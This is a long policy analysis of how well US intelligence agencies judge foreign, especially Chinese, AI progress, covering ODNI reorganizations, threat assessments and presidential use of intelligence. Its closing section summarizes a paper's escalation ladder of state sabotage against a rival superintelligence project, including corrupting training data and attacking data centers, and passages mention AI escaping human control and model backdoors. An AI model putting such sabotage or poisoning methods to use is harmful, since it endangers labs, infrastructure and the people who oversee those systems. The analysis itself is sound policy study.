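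In August 2025, Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC's long-range forecasting arm, which produced a *Global Trends* report every four years. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganization says that a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. ODNI has not published the draft, so outsiders can't check the first charge. The second charge is strange because the agencies' own rules forbid analysts to shape their judgments to suit a policy.

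The group would have been little help in judging whether a report that one Chinese lab had automated its research was true, but well suited to studying what might follow if it were, such as how quickly other countries could catch up. Gabbard also abolished the External Research Council, which ODNI described as a group of partisan appointees in senior advisory roles. ODNI has not announced a replacement that would bring in outside AI researchers.

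The emerging technology office has done better, at least as ODNI describes it. ODNI said in a job notice that it created the office because of growing demand for better intelligence on disruptive technologies and supply chains. It now calls the office a "top-tier mission priority" and says the office leads the agencies' collection and analysis on emerging technologies but also supports trade negotiations. An archived ODNI page lists the office's director as Ricky Gill, who previously handled South and Central Asia at the White House. A good manager needn't be a machine learning expert, but the staff would then have to supply that expertise, and ODNI doesn't say how many people work there.

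### Borrowed expertise

Much of the government's technical knowledge of AI is outside the main intelligence agencies. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has done the most visible work on Chinese models, but it is small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024, less than a tenth of the initial funding for Britain's institute. In July 2025, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of IAPS pointed out that no law established CAISI, though the Action Plan mentioned it 17 times, and urged Congress to give it adequate resources.

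CAISI's skills would also be of limited use in the test case unless a spy had stolen the lab's model, because CAISI tests systems and a report about secret research doesn't include a system to test. Testing has limits even when a model is available. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China warned in a joint report that Chinese models may differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

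The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, with experts on nuclear weapons, chips and very large computers. Since 2024 its nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic to test whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear information. The laboratories could answer the test case's question about compute well, because their staff run very large computers every day. One of these, El Capitan, was the world's fastest supercomputer when it entered service and has about 44,000 processors suited to AI.

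But the laboratories have not trained a frontier model, and running simulations of nuclear explosions doesn't teach anyone which parts of AI research are hardest to automate. Other agencies may also give the laboratories' advice too little weight, as most did in 2002 when they rejected the Energy Department's correct view of Iraq's aluminum tubes. Analysts in other agencies have to recognize which questions need a laboratory's help, and senior officials have to take the laboratory's answers seriously enough.

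### The case that the agencies know more than they show

The agencies have strong technical departments, and much of their best work is secret. The NSA employs many mathematicians. The CIA has its Directorate of Science and Technology, and In-Q-Tel connects the agency to startups. Since 2019, IARPA has funded research on finding hidden backdoors in AI models. The agencies can also consult outside scientists with clearances, including members of JASON, which has advised the government since 1960.

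Cryptography offers the best precedent for hidden expertise. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM strengthen an encryption standard against a method of attack that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990. The NSA's experts were far ahead of outsiders, who wondered for more than a decade whether the agency had weakened the standard. The intelligence agencies could similarly have a team that understands AI research very well and never publishes.

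The comparison with NSA cryptography is weaker than it looks because the NSA led that field when few other organizations hired large numbers of cryptographers, whereas private companies now hire most leading AI researchers and own most of the computers they need. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Intelligence Innovation* (2024) states that industry and private institutions hold the advantage over governments in innovation. A secret government team could still be very good at understanding other people's models, but it would be hard to give it the experience of people who train frontier models for a living.

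The public record contains some signs of competence. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agencies' September 2026 advisory on distillation described "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" tactics. The advisory details how Chinese companies avoided detection. Whoever wrote it understood both the networks and why a lab would want another model's answers. But tracing suspicious accounts is closer to the agencies' traditional work than judging research progress.

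Other signs are less encouraging. The CIA's deputy director has admitted that the agencies historically monitored technology too little. The Special Competitive Studies Project argues that commercial and independent researchers are ahead of the agencies on a growing range of subjects, including China's domestic chip production. The project advocates reform, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but several of its staff have worked in intelligence and have the experience to judge. Chip production is also easier for an intelligence service to study than a lab's research methods.

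The CIA may also have lost the unit most clearly responsible for foreign technology. *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an online digest, reports that the agency dissolved its Transnational and Technology Mission Center and moved the center's work elsewhere. This is weak evidence, and the specialists may simply have moved to other offices.

Successes are less likely to become public than failures, so the public record probably makes the agencies look worse than they are. Even so, it gives much more reason to trust their judgments about deception and compute than about how far a lab has automated its research. A few engineers from an American frontier lab might be more useful on that last question than any government office.

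### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the government collect and share more intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the intelligence agencies would do this with several other bodies, including the Energy Department, CAISI and the National Security Council. Oliver Guest of IAPS called the recommendation critical, citing the surprise over DeepSeek.

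It was a small part of a long plan. Curl, who compiled an online index of the plan, counts about 125 to 150 actions for federal agencies and finds this one on page 6, in a passage about encouraging Americans to adopt AI. The White House set no deadline for it and did not require anyone to report on the results.

Two other recommendations bear on the agencies' technical depth. One was to recruit "leading AI researchers," as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, to evaluate AI systems for the government. The other was for the Defense Department, with ODNI, to regularly compare how far American and foreign national security organizations had adopted AI. Breaking Defense describes this more loosely as assessing adversaries' progress in AI. The White House called the comparisons net assessments, which suggests that officials saw the need for them. But they would show whether China's army uses AI more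 widely than America's, not which country has the better models.

Jenny Marron of IAPS pointed out at the time that the three executive orders issued with the plan covered only its measures to promote American AI. More than ten months later, in June 2026, Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize foreign AI, so Congress now knows which official to ask about it.

| What the plan recommended in July 2025 | What the public could see by December 2026 |
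|---|---|
| More intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | a presidential order to the Director of National Intelligence in June 2026, and the advisory on distillation in September |
| Comparisons of AI adoption by national security organizations | no published comparison |
| Recruitment of leading AI researchers | no published figures for the intelligence agencies |
| Evaluation of Chinese models by CAISI | several published assessments |

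CAISI's part of the work is the easiest to see because it publishes results, so the table probably understates what the intelligence agencies have done. They may have collected a great deal since July 2025, but the 2026 threat assessment, which ODNI released almost eight months after the plan, gives no indication of it.

### Proposals for reform

Most reformers want to bring more outside expertise into the agencies, but they disagree about how. The proposals below would help with different parts of the test case.

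| Proposal | Who made it | What it would add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology net assessment, with a yearly briefing for Congress and the public | Special Competitive Studies Project | an American baseline, ready before the report arrives | AI changes too fast for a yearly document |
| A technology advisory council from industry and universities | Special Competitive Studies Project | advice on which research tasks matter most | members' employers may have a stake in the answer |
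| Postings of one to two years at AI companies, and contracts of two to five years for outside experts | Special Competitive Studies Project | analysts who have seen a frontier lab at work | staff may not come back, and their knowledge ages quickly |
| A reserve of AI experts who already have clearances | Labrador, IAPS | help within days | conflicts of interest |
| A separate agency for open-source intelligence | Zegart, Stanford HAI | earlier notice of papers, hiring and new companies | it can't see inside a secretive lab |

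The net assessment would do most to change the agencies' habits. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the NIC and the emerging technology office to prepare it with help from US and allied companies, and to present it alongside the Annual Threat Assessment. Members of Congress could then ask each year whether the American lead had grown, and compare the answer with the previous year's. Analysts would also have a regular reason to talk to American labs, which is better than first contacting them during a crisis.

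A yearly assessment would go out of date quickly. One from March 2026 would have missed Kimi K3 and three of Anthropic's unreleased models. A public version would also have to leave out most of what companies disclosed in confidence, since Chinese labs would read it. Classified updates every few months, with a short public summary once a year, would probably work better.

The choice of who would write the net assessment is also awkward. The NIC has lost many senior people since the proposal was made. Clayton, who would oversee the assessment, also leads the White House's "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions", according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), and the assessment would partly measure whether that policy was working. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the agencies to record dissents in the classified version and by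 having outside experts review it.

The proposals also conflict with the drive to shrink ODNI. Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed in 2025 to cap ODNI's full-time staff at 650. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants to move the CIA's open-source center under the Director of National Intelligence and add at least 100 people to it. Congress could do both only by exempting the center from the cap or by cutting other parts of ODNI further.

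Labrador's reserve looks the most useful for a report that needs an answer this week. The agencies could show the source's exact words to people who have recently trained large models, and ask them which details sound right and what to ask the source next. Some of these experts would work for companies that benefit when Washington fears China, so the agencies would do well to consult people from several companies separately and compare their answers.

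Even with the reserve, the agencies would lack part of the American baseline. An engineer from OpenAI or Anthropic could explain how a lab might automate its research, but would normally need the employer's permission to reveal how much of its own research it had automated. The government would have to arrange that permission with the companies in advance.

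## Do intelligence products treat AI as decisive or as one threat among many?

In their joint public products, the US intelligence agencies present AI as important but not decisive. They gave it its own section in the 2026 threat assessment but did not claim that the country with the best AI will dominate the others. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has come much closer to that claim when speaking for himself. The public record doesn't show whether the agencies have judged that AI won't be decisive or don't know.

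### What each answer would look like

The argument that AI will be decisive is common outside government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a popular essay that AGI would "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", as quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, imagines defense officials asking whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". If this argument is right, the gap between American and Chinese models, which several testers put at four to eight months, is one of the most important numbers in national security.

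An intelligence agency that saw AI as decisive would probably put it at or near the top of its list of threats and discuss it at length. It would state outright that leadership in AI will determine the balance of power, estimate at least roughly when, and call for more intelligence collection on foreign labs. An agency that saw AI as one threat among many would mostly mention it as a tool that hackers, armies and propagandists use, and would not change its collection priorities.

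Rank and length are the weakest of these signs because they depend heavily on a document's format. A claim about the balance of power is more informative, though an official can make one much more easily in a speech than in a text that 18 agencies have to endorse. Collection priorities are the best evidence, because an agency that moves a Chinese-speaking officer from missiles to AI labs will learn less about missiles and so has to believe the change is worthwhile. However, agencies rarely announce such changes.

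### The criteria applied

| Product | Rank | Space | Does AI settle the balance of power? | Time horizon | Call to shift collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment, March 2026 | second chapter, but not a top homeland concern | about 370 words in 34 pages | no | none for AI capabilities | none |
| Homeland Security assessment for 2025 | not in the headline list of threats | passages under several other threats | no | the coming year | none reported |
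| Five Eyes warning, June 2026 | the only subject | all of it | no, but AI will transform cyber operations | "months" | none |
| Ratcliffe, June and December 2026 | technology level with China | a few sentences on frontier AI | nearly | none | none |

ODNI makes the strongest claim in the 2026 threat assessment at the start of the technology chapter, where it writes that leadership in emerging technologies is "increasingly defining global power and influence", with AI and quantum computing at the center of the competition. That could mean that technology decides which countries are powerful, or only that it matters more than it used to. In the foreword, the agencies expect AI and quantum computing to have "a significant impact on national security", a description that also fits many other things.

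ODNI used stronger language about quantum computing than about AI. It said early developers of quantum computers will give their countries "an extraordinary technological advantage", while leadership in AI brings only a "first-mover advantage". The quantum claim is easier to defend because it concerns a specific capability, breaking other countries' encryption. But the agencies were willing to make a dramatic claim about quantum computing in a public document, and they didn't make one about AI.

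ODNI also wrote nothing about how hard it is to collect intelligence on foreign AI labs, though it acknowledged in the chapter on weapons of mass destruction that dual-use technologies make it harder for the agencies to "collect on and detect" new weapons. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, had admitted the previous summer that the agencies had not watched technology well enough, so ODNI could easily have justified a similar sentence about AI.

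The Department of Homeland Security, whose intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community, writes its own yearly threat assessment. The 2025 edition, released in October 2024, lists violent extremists, criminal organizations, hostile states and hackers as its headline threats, according to ABC News' *DHS report warns violent extremists pose threat to election workers* (2024). AI's absence from that list means little, since every item is a person, group or government. The department's wording about AI is more informative. It expected hackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their ability to write malware, as MeriTalk reported, and described the technology as "adding layers of complexity to the threats we face".

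That was a reasonable view in October 2024, but it is poor evidence of what the department thinks now. In *Leaked Doc*, the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein describes a draft of the 2026 edition that has four sections, on the border, critical infrastructure, the economy and public safety, and treats domestic extremism as the main concern. He does not mention AI, but his article is about domestic terrorism, so the draft may still cover AI.

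The Five Eyes warning is the most urgent of the four products and the narrowest. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), six officials from the alliance's cyber agencies wrote that frontier AI would fundamentally transform cyberattack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They advised business leaders to install security updates faster, replace old systems, limit access and rehearse for incidents. The officials acknowledged that none of this advice was new. They named no country and, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, cited no secret sources.

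The officials' job is to defend networks, so their statement is better evidence of what defenders fear than of how analysts see the balance of power. They forecast how AI would affect cybersecurity, not when China would catch up with the United States. But Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the statement underscored what experts had told his committee, that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier AI.

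Ratcliffe comes closest to treating AI as decisive. In an earlier memo quoted in Fox News' *China poses a ‘geopolitical risk’, GOP senator argues*, he wrote that technologies like AI and quantum computing "will define the future of national security and geopolitical power". In December 2026 he argued that AI could determine the global balance of power for decades, according to Enikos. But he usually speaks of technology in general. In his June speech he named quantum computing and biotechnology alongside AI as forces "rewriting the reality of conflict". Similarly, the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2025 assessment, excerpted in beSpacific's *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, listed AI first among seven fields that were "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict".

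Ellis made a more modest claim than Ratcliffe. He said the winner of the AI race would set the global standard for technology, according to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Setting that standard would bring a country large commercial and political benefits, but it could do so without gaining any power to coerce its rivals.

Ellis has also provided the only public figures on collection. He said the CIA doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology in 2025 and tripled its open-source reporting on emerging technology, according to Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026). A table in the same article gives the first increase as 200 percent, which would be a tripling, so the figures may be unreliable. If they are roughly right, they are the best sign that the CIA now gives technology more weight. But "technology" includes chips, biotechnology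 and much else, and the total could still be small if the CIA started with few reports.

### Three readings of the 2026 assessment

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) presents AI as a "cross-cutting force" that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* similarly concludes that the agencies now treat AI as "a central driver of power and strategic risk".

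AI is more prominent than in 2025, but there is much less support for the claim that it cuts across other threats. Outside the foreword and the technology chapter, the agencies mention AI only twice, once in a passage on future warfare and once in the overview of China. They do not mention it when discussing Russia, Iran, North Korea, terrorism or cyber threats. Defense One described the AI-assisted extortion campaign in Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard's testimony as "China-run", but in the remarks ODNI published, Gabbard blamed only "cyber actors".

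Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the agencies believe AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there", and he agrees with them. As evidence he quotes three sentences from the 2026 assessment, two about human control and one about the "significant impact" of emerging technologies, and calls them the "sum total" of what the agencies wrote about AI's dangers.

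That list omits ODNI's statement that other powers' progress in AI is challenging American economic and national security advantages, which is also a danger, though not an apocalyptic one. Two of the three quotations also fit his argument badly. A machine that escapes human control would be a new kind of threat, not a larger version of an old one. His main support for the idea that AI magnifies existing threats comes from the Homeland Security assessment, which was almost two years old when he wrote. Even that assessment included some threats that could not have existed before AI, such as attackers corrupting its training data.

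Klippenstein correctly notes that the agencies wrote nothing about human extinction or superintelligence, but leaving a danger out of a short public document doesn't mean they judged it unlikely.

In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) complain that the assessment "hedges on the most pressing threats". They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Their complaint is about hostile cyber operations already under way, the most likely form of a crisis over Taiwan, and the assessment's account of Europe, not about AI. They praise the technology chapter for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for adversaries.

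Klippenstein and the two FDD analysts agree that AI mainly strengthens existing threats, though he finds this reassuring and they don't. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) similarly argues that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. The disagreement is about how much AI magnifies them. In March 1945 nearly 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night, and five months later a single plane destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. Even if the atomic bomb only magnified the existing threat of air raids, it did so enough to change world politics. Saying that AI magnifies existing threats therefore doesn't settle whether it is decisive, and the agencies have not published any estimate of the size of the effect.

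US intelligence products probably treat AI as one threat among many. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies, after top homeland concerns that include drug cartels, migration and terrorism.

### Why the tone is moderate

The assessment's format partly explains its restraint about AI in earlier years, but not in 2026. The agencies organized the 2025 edition around countries and other actors, which left no natural place for a general judgment about AI. The 2026 edition had a technology chapter, which the agencies could have opened with any claim about AI.

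The assessment's focus on the next year is also only a partial explanation. It would justify leaving out a system that might arrive in 2032, but the agencies forecast missile numbers for 2035 in the same document, and their introduction allowed for threats where early attention could prevent worse ones later. By June, the Five Eyes officials thought AI would transform cyber operations within months, well inside the period the assessment covers. The agencies may have become more worried in between, since Anthropic announced only in April, after the assessment's March 14 cutoff, that it was withholding its Mythos model.

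Joint drafting may explain the mild wording, since all the agencies had to accept it, whereas Ratcliffe needs nobody's agreement to compare AI models to nuclear weapons. But joint drafting doesn't always remove strong language. The same agencies accepted "extraordinary" in the passage on quantum computing, and in 2024 they wrote that AI was entering its "industrial age". Strong language is more likely to be removed where the agencies disagree. They may well disagree about AI, but the assessment records no dissents on the subject.

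The need to protect secrets explains the missing details better than it explains the tone. The agencies couldn't describe what a source in a Chinese lab had told them, but they could write, without endangering anyone, that AI may decide the balance of power, as Ratcliffe has more or less said in public. The classified version could be more alarming or more skeptical, and outsiders can't check.

The remaining explanations, ignorance and considered judgment, are the hardest to tell apart. The military section of the 2026 assessment contains some evidence of judgment. ODNI wrote that armies can make up for a lack of sophisticated weapons with large numbers of cheap ones, and that both sides in Ukraine had found ways to counter new drones and other autonomous weapons within weeks. Both observations are good reasons to doubt that a lead in one technology decides wars. But the agencies did not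 apply them to frontier AI, which might improve faster than opponents could respond.

There is also some evidence of ignorance, since Ellis and Ratcliffe have both acknowledged uncertainty about how soon more powerful AI will arrive. But analysts who knew they were ignorant could have said so, as they did about quantum computing. Explaining why AI would not be decisive, perhaps because rivals copy new models within months, would suggest a considered judgment. The agencies did neither in what they published. Both explanations could be true if some agencies had a firm view and others had none.

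### Politics and the missing disinformation

In prepared remarks published by ODNI, Gabbard told senators that the assessment followed "the structure of priorities laid out in the National Security Strategy", starting with the homeland. The order of topics therefore reflects the president's priorities. This is legitimate, because a president is entitled to decide which questions matter most, though political influence becomes a problem when it changes the answers. Because the order reflects those priorities, it is even weaker evidence of what analysts think about AI.

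The disappearance of AI disinformation from the 2026 assessment is more serious. According to Defense One, then-Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines said at the 2024 hearing that Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns in Ukraine, and CIA Director William Burns said that extremists in the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire lone attackers. In their 2025 assessment, the agencies covered Chinese influence operations that used AI. In 2026, they discussed terrorist propaganda at length and listed disinformation among Russia's tools, but did not mention AI in either passage.

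Defense One places this in the context of the Republican Party's campaign against efforts to counter misinformation, which included closing a State Department office. The timing fits, but the 2025 edition complicates that explanation because it came out under the same president and director. Gabbard had been director for only about six weeks, though, so analysts had probably written much of it before she took office.

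The agencies could have concluded that AI disinformation was less dangerous than they had feared, but then it is odd that they didn't say so, since they reported good news on fentanyl deaths and illegal migration in the same document. Under the agencies' own standards, analysts are also supposed to explain changes in their judgments. The omission could also reflect a loss of staff. In August 2025 ODNI announced that it would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the agencies' work on such campaigns. The subject could then have disappeared from the document without anyone telling an analyst to remove it, although closing the center was itself a political decision.

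There is better evidence of pressure on the National Intelligence Council over its assessment of a Venezuelan gang. In May 2025 The New York Times published emails in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff asked for changes to the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or Trump. Gabbard dismissed the council's two leaders that month, and her office described the dismissals as a step against politicized intelligence. No similar emails about AI have become public. The case makes political editing of the AI passages plausible, but doesn't show that it happened.

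The AI section doesn't read like pure political messaging. Its emphasis on American leadership suited the administration, but its repeated warnings about human control were less useful to a government that was encouraging companies and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. The section also has only two sentences on Chinese AI, and an administration that wanted to alarm the public about China would have had reason to ask for much more.

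### The "Super Intelligence" order

In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "Super Intelligence". Croxton (2026) described this in *'Super Intelligence'* as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". On September 29 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the new name, though it left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

The order probably covers the intelligence agencies' public documents, since ODNI and the CIA are federal agencies and the NSA has already renamed its AI Security Center. It is less clear whether the order governs the wording of a classified estimate or the president's daily brief. The 2027 threat assessment will be the first to show how the agencies apply the order to their most visible analysis.

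Replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" blurs a distinction analysts need, because superintelligence usually means something more capable than even AGI. In March 2026 the agencies called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space". If that read "the Super Intelligence space", a reader could easily conclude that Chinese labs were close to building machines that outthink humans. A report that Chinese factories were adopting Super Intelligence might only be about software that inspects parts.

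The opposite mistake could be worse. Alibaba's chief executive has publicly named artificial superintelligence as the company's goal. If a source reported that Alibaba believed it had nearly achieved this, an analyst who wrote "Alibaba reports major progress in Super Intelligence" would be following the order but obscuring the report's most important word, "superintelligence". The capital letters might help a careful reader, but officials often get intelligence in spoken briefings, where the two terms sound the same.

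Analysts can avoid most of the confusion by describing what a system does. "The lab's model completes month-long research projects without human help" means the same thing whatever the government calls the technology. Analysts could also define both terms at the start of a document, as would fit the agencies' rules on clear writing. Outsiders who find no mention of "AI" in the 2027 assessment should search for the new name before concluding that the agencies have lost interest.

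## Would a president act on an intelligence judgment about a rival's AGI?

A president would probably act on such a judgment if it matched what the president already believed, and might well set it aside otherwise. The best public evidence is from June 2025, when President Trump rejected the intelligence agencies' agreed judgment about Iran's nuclear program and bombed three nuclear sites there within days. The public record contains no comparable decision about AI.

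### From the analyst to the president

An intelligence judgment about a rival's AGI would formally reach the president through the President's Daily Brief. CIA officers write much of the brief's analysis, but The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief* reports that in 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, began moving its assembly from CIA headquarters to ODNI. An item on a Chinese AI lab would have to compete for space with items on wars and terrorist plots, and the president would then have to pay attention to it. The article cites Politico's finding that Trump attended only 12 briefings between his inauguration and early May 2025, less than one a week. That figure excludes anything he read or heard in other meetings.

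Gabbard's team also discussed presenting the brief as a video in the style of Fox News, with more on trade and the economy, according to an NBC News report relayed by the Latin Times. A spokesperson called the report "fake news". AI might get more attention in that format because it is an economic subject as well as a military one. But a short video may be a poor way to explain that a judgment rests on one doubtful source.

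Lillis, Atwood and Cohen reported for CNN in April 2025 that the administration had tightly restricted access to the brief, partly because of leaks during Trump's first term. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, November 2026) reported that intelligence sharing with Congress and across the government had slowed and at times stopped. Secrecy protects sources but makes it less likely that someone who understands AI will see a report and warn the president that it doesn't make sense.

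The CIA director has more direct access to the president. John Ratcliffe said in December 2026 that he had personally delivered Trump's warning of military action to Cuba's leaders, according to PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026). A president who trusts him with that task would probably also listen to him about a Chinese AI lab. But a director can mix personal opinions with the analysts' judgment, and the president may not be able to tell them apart.

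Other advisers then argue about what to do, and they consider more than the intelligence. Jay Clayton, the current director of national intelligence, said before taking office that the United States could still work with Beijing "on the world stage economically", according to The Star's *Trump intelligence pick to play ‘helpful’ role in agreeing economic strategy* (2026). A warning about a Chinese lab could wreck a trade negotiation, so some advisers would have reason to play it down, while those who wanted tighter controls on chips might exaggerate it.

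### Where officials say their views came from

Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations have described being influenced by public sources. Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI system turns on people. Biden had also seen demonstrations of voice cloning. Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, an online scenario in which a small lead in AI becomes decisive. That August, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models had similar scores.

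None of them credited an intelligence report, but that is only weak evidence that intelligence played no part, since officials can't discuss classified reports in public. These accounts also don't explain what Trump himself thinks about AGI. They do show that a film, an essay and a product launch can each reach the top of the government without an analyst's help.

Company executives are in an even better position. They can show a president a working model and answer questions about it, and they know what their labs have not released. Before the DeepSeek surprise, OpenAI told senior officials how far ahead it believed it was. A photograph accompanying Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, shows Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, with Trump outside the White House on the day in September 2026 when Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The article, about experts who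 think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, is the kind of press report that would compete with a classified estimate.

A public release is also easier to believe than a secret report. When DeepSeek released R1, officials could try the model themselves and watch chip stocks fall. Presidents especially need intelligence about unreleased models, but those reports are the hardest to believe. If a spy reports that a lab has a much stronger model in private, the president has to trust the agencies.

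The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a leader who feared that it could might attack to prevent it.

### Iran, June 2025

On March 25, 2025, Gabbard told senators that the agencies still assessed that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran had more enriched uranium than any country without nuclear weapons had ever had. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* contains her full remarks.

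Israel began bombing Iran on June 13. Four days later a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony. "I don't care what she said," Trump replied. "I think they were very close to having one." On June 20 he said his intelligence community was "wrong". American aircraft struck the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan the next day.

"Very close" could mean several things. FactCheck.org collected some of the estimates, and *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reported the agencies' own estimate of how close Iran was to a usable weapon.

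| What Iran would have | Time needed, as of June 2025 | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | about a week | US Central Command |
| weapons-grade uranium for up to ten bombs | three weeks | US Central Command |
| a crude nuclear device | several more months | the head of the Arms Control Association |
| a weapon it could deliver to a target of its choice | up to three years | US intelligence agencies, according to CNN's sources |

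An ODNI official told FactCheck.org that Trump's and Gabbard's statements were "congruent", since a country can be close to a bomb without building one. That is a fair reading of Trump's first remark, but it is much harder to reconcile with his statement three days later that the agencies were wrong.

Trump's advisers made a better argument than he did. Ratcliffe told senators in a closed hearing that the agencies' judgment that Iran had not decided to build a bomb was of limited use. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards down the field, according to *CIA Director* (Strobel, 2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the question of whether Iran's leader had ordered a weapon "irrelevant" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2025). He said Iran had everything it needed to build one, and that this was "more than enough". Someone could accept the agencies' judgment and still agree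 with Rubio, because by the time the agencies detected an order, it might be too late to stop the bomb.

After the strikes, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a classified report that the attacks had set Iran back by "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. CIA Director John Ratcliffe disagreed, citing new intelligence that Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites (*Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2025). Trump acknowledged the "we don't know" in the intelligence but set that uncertainty aside, saying, "I think we can take the 'we don't know.' It was very severe" (quoted by Defense One (2025)).

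The same problem came up again in Congress in March 2026, after a larger war with Iran had begun. In written testimony, Gabbard said that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment program since the strikes. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the agencies had judged that there was an imminent nuclear threat, she replied that only the president could determine that (Sen. Ossoff's office, *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*). The next day, Representative Jimmy Gomez asked her why the agencies had jobs if the president could ignore them (ABC News, *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump*).

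Three months later, the agencies were more worried than Trump. They doubted that Iran would keep the nuclear commitments in a deal to end the war, partly because Iranian officials described the talks differently among themselves. Trump remained optimistic, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA's Ratcliffe warns Trump about Iran's willingness to abandon nuke*. He was more alarmed than the agencies in 2025 and less alarmed in 2026, and both times his view supported the policy he was pursuing.

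### What carries over to AI

The distinction between capability and intent applies well to AGI. The agencies might report that a Chinese lab has the chips and methods to hand all its research over to AI, but that nobody there has decided to do it. A president who reasoned as Rubio did would consider the capability enough reason to act.

"Close to AGI" is even vaguer than "close to a bomb", so advisers could cite the same estimate to support opposite policies. Experts and members of Congress who met at the Capitol in September 2025 preferred to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026).

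The Iran case differs in other ways from a judgment about Chinese AGI. International inspectors had measured Iran's stockpile at more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, so hardly anyone disputed Iran's capability. Nobody inspects Chinese AI labs, so US agencies might disagree about China's capability as well as its intent. Trump also joined a war that Israel had already started, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, while China has hundreds.

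*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But it adds that a leader might risk war, as President Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, particularly if there were clear evidence that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Intelligence agencies would have to provide that evidence.

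### The argument that states would sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would act against a rival's superintelligence project, mostly by means short of war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt and Wang come from the technology industry. The three argue that a rival could use a superintelligence to dominate other states, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

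"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses that begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. The lab might not notice, because training runs often go wrong anyway. The third step is open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. The fourth is missile strikes, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary, and the last is threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. A government could bury its data centers, but by the paper's estimate construction would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

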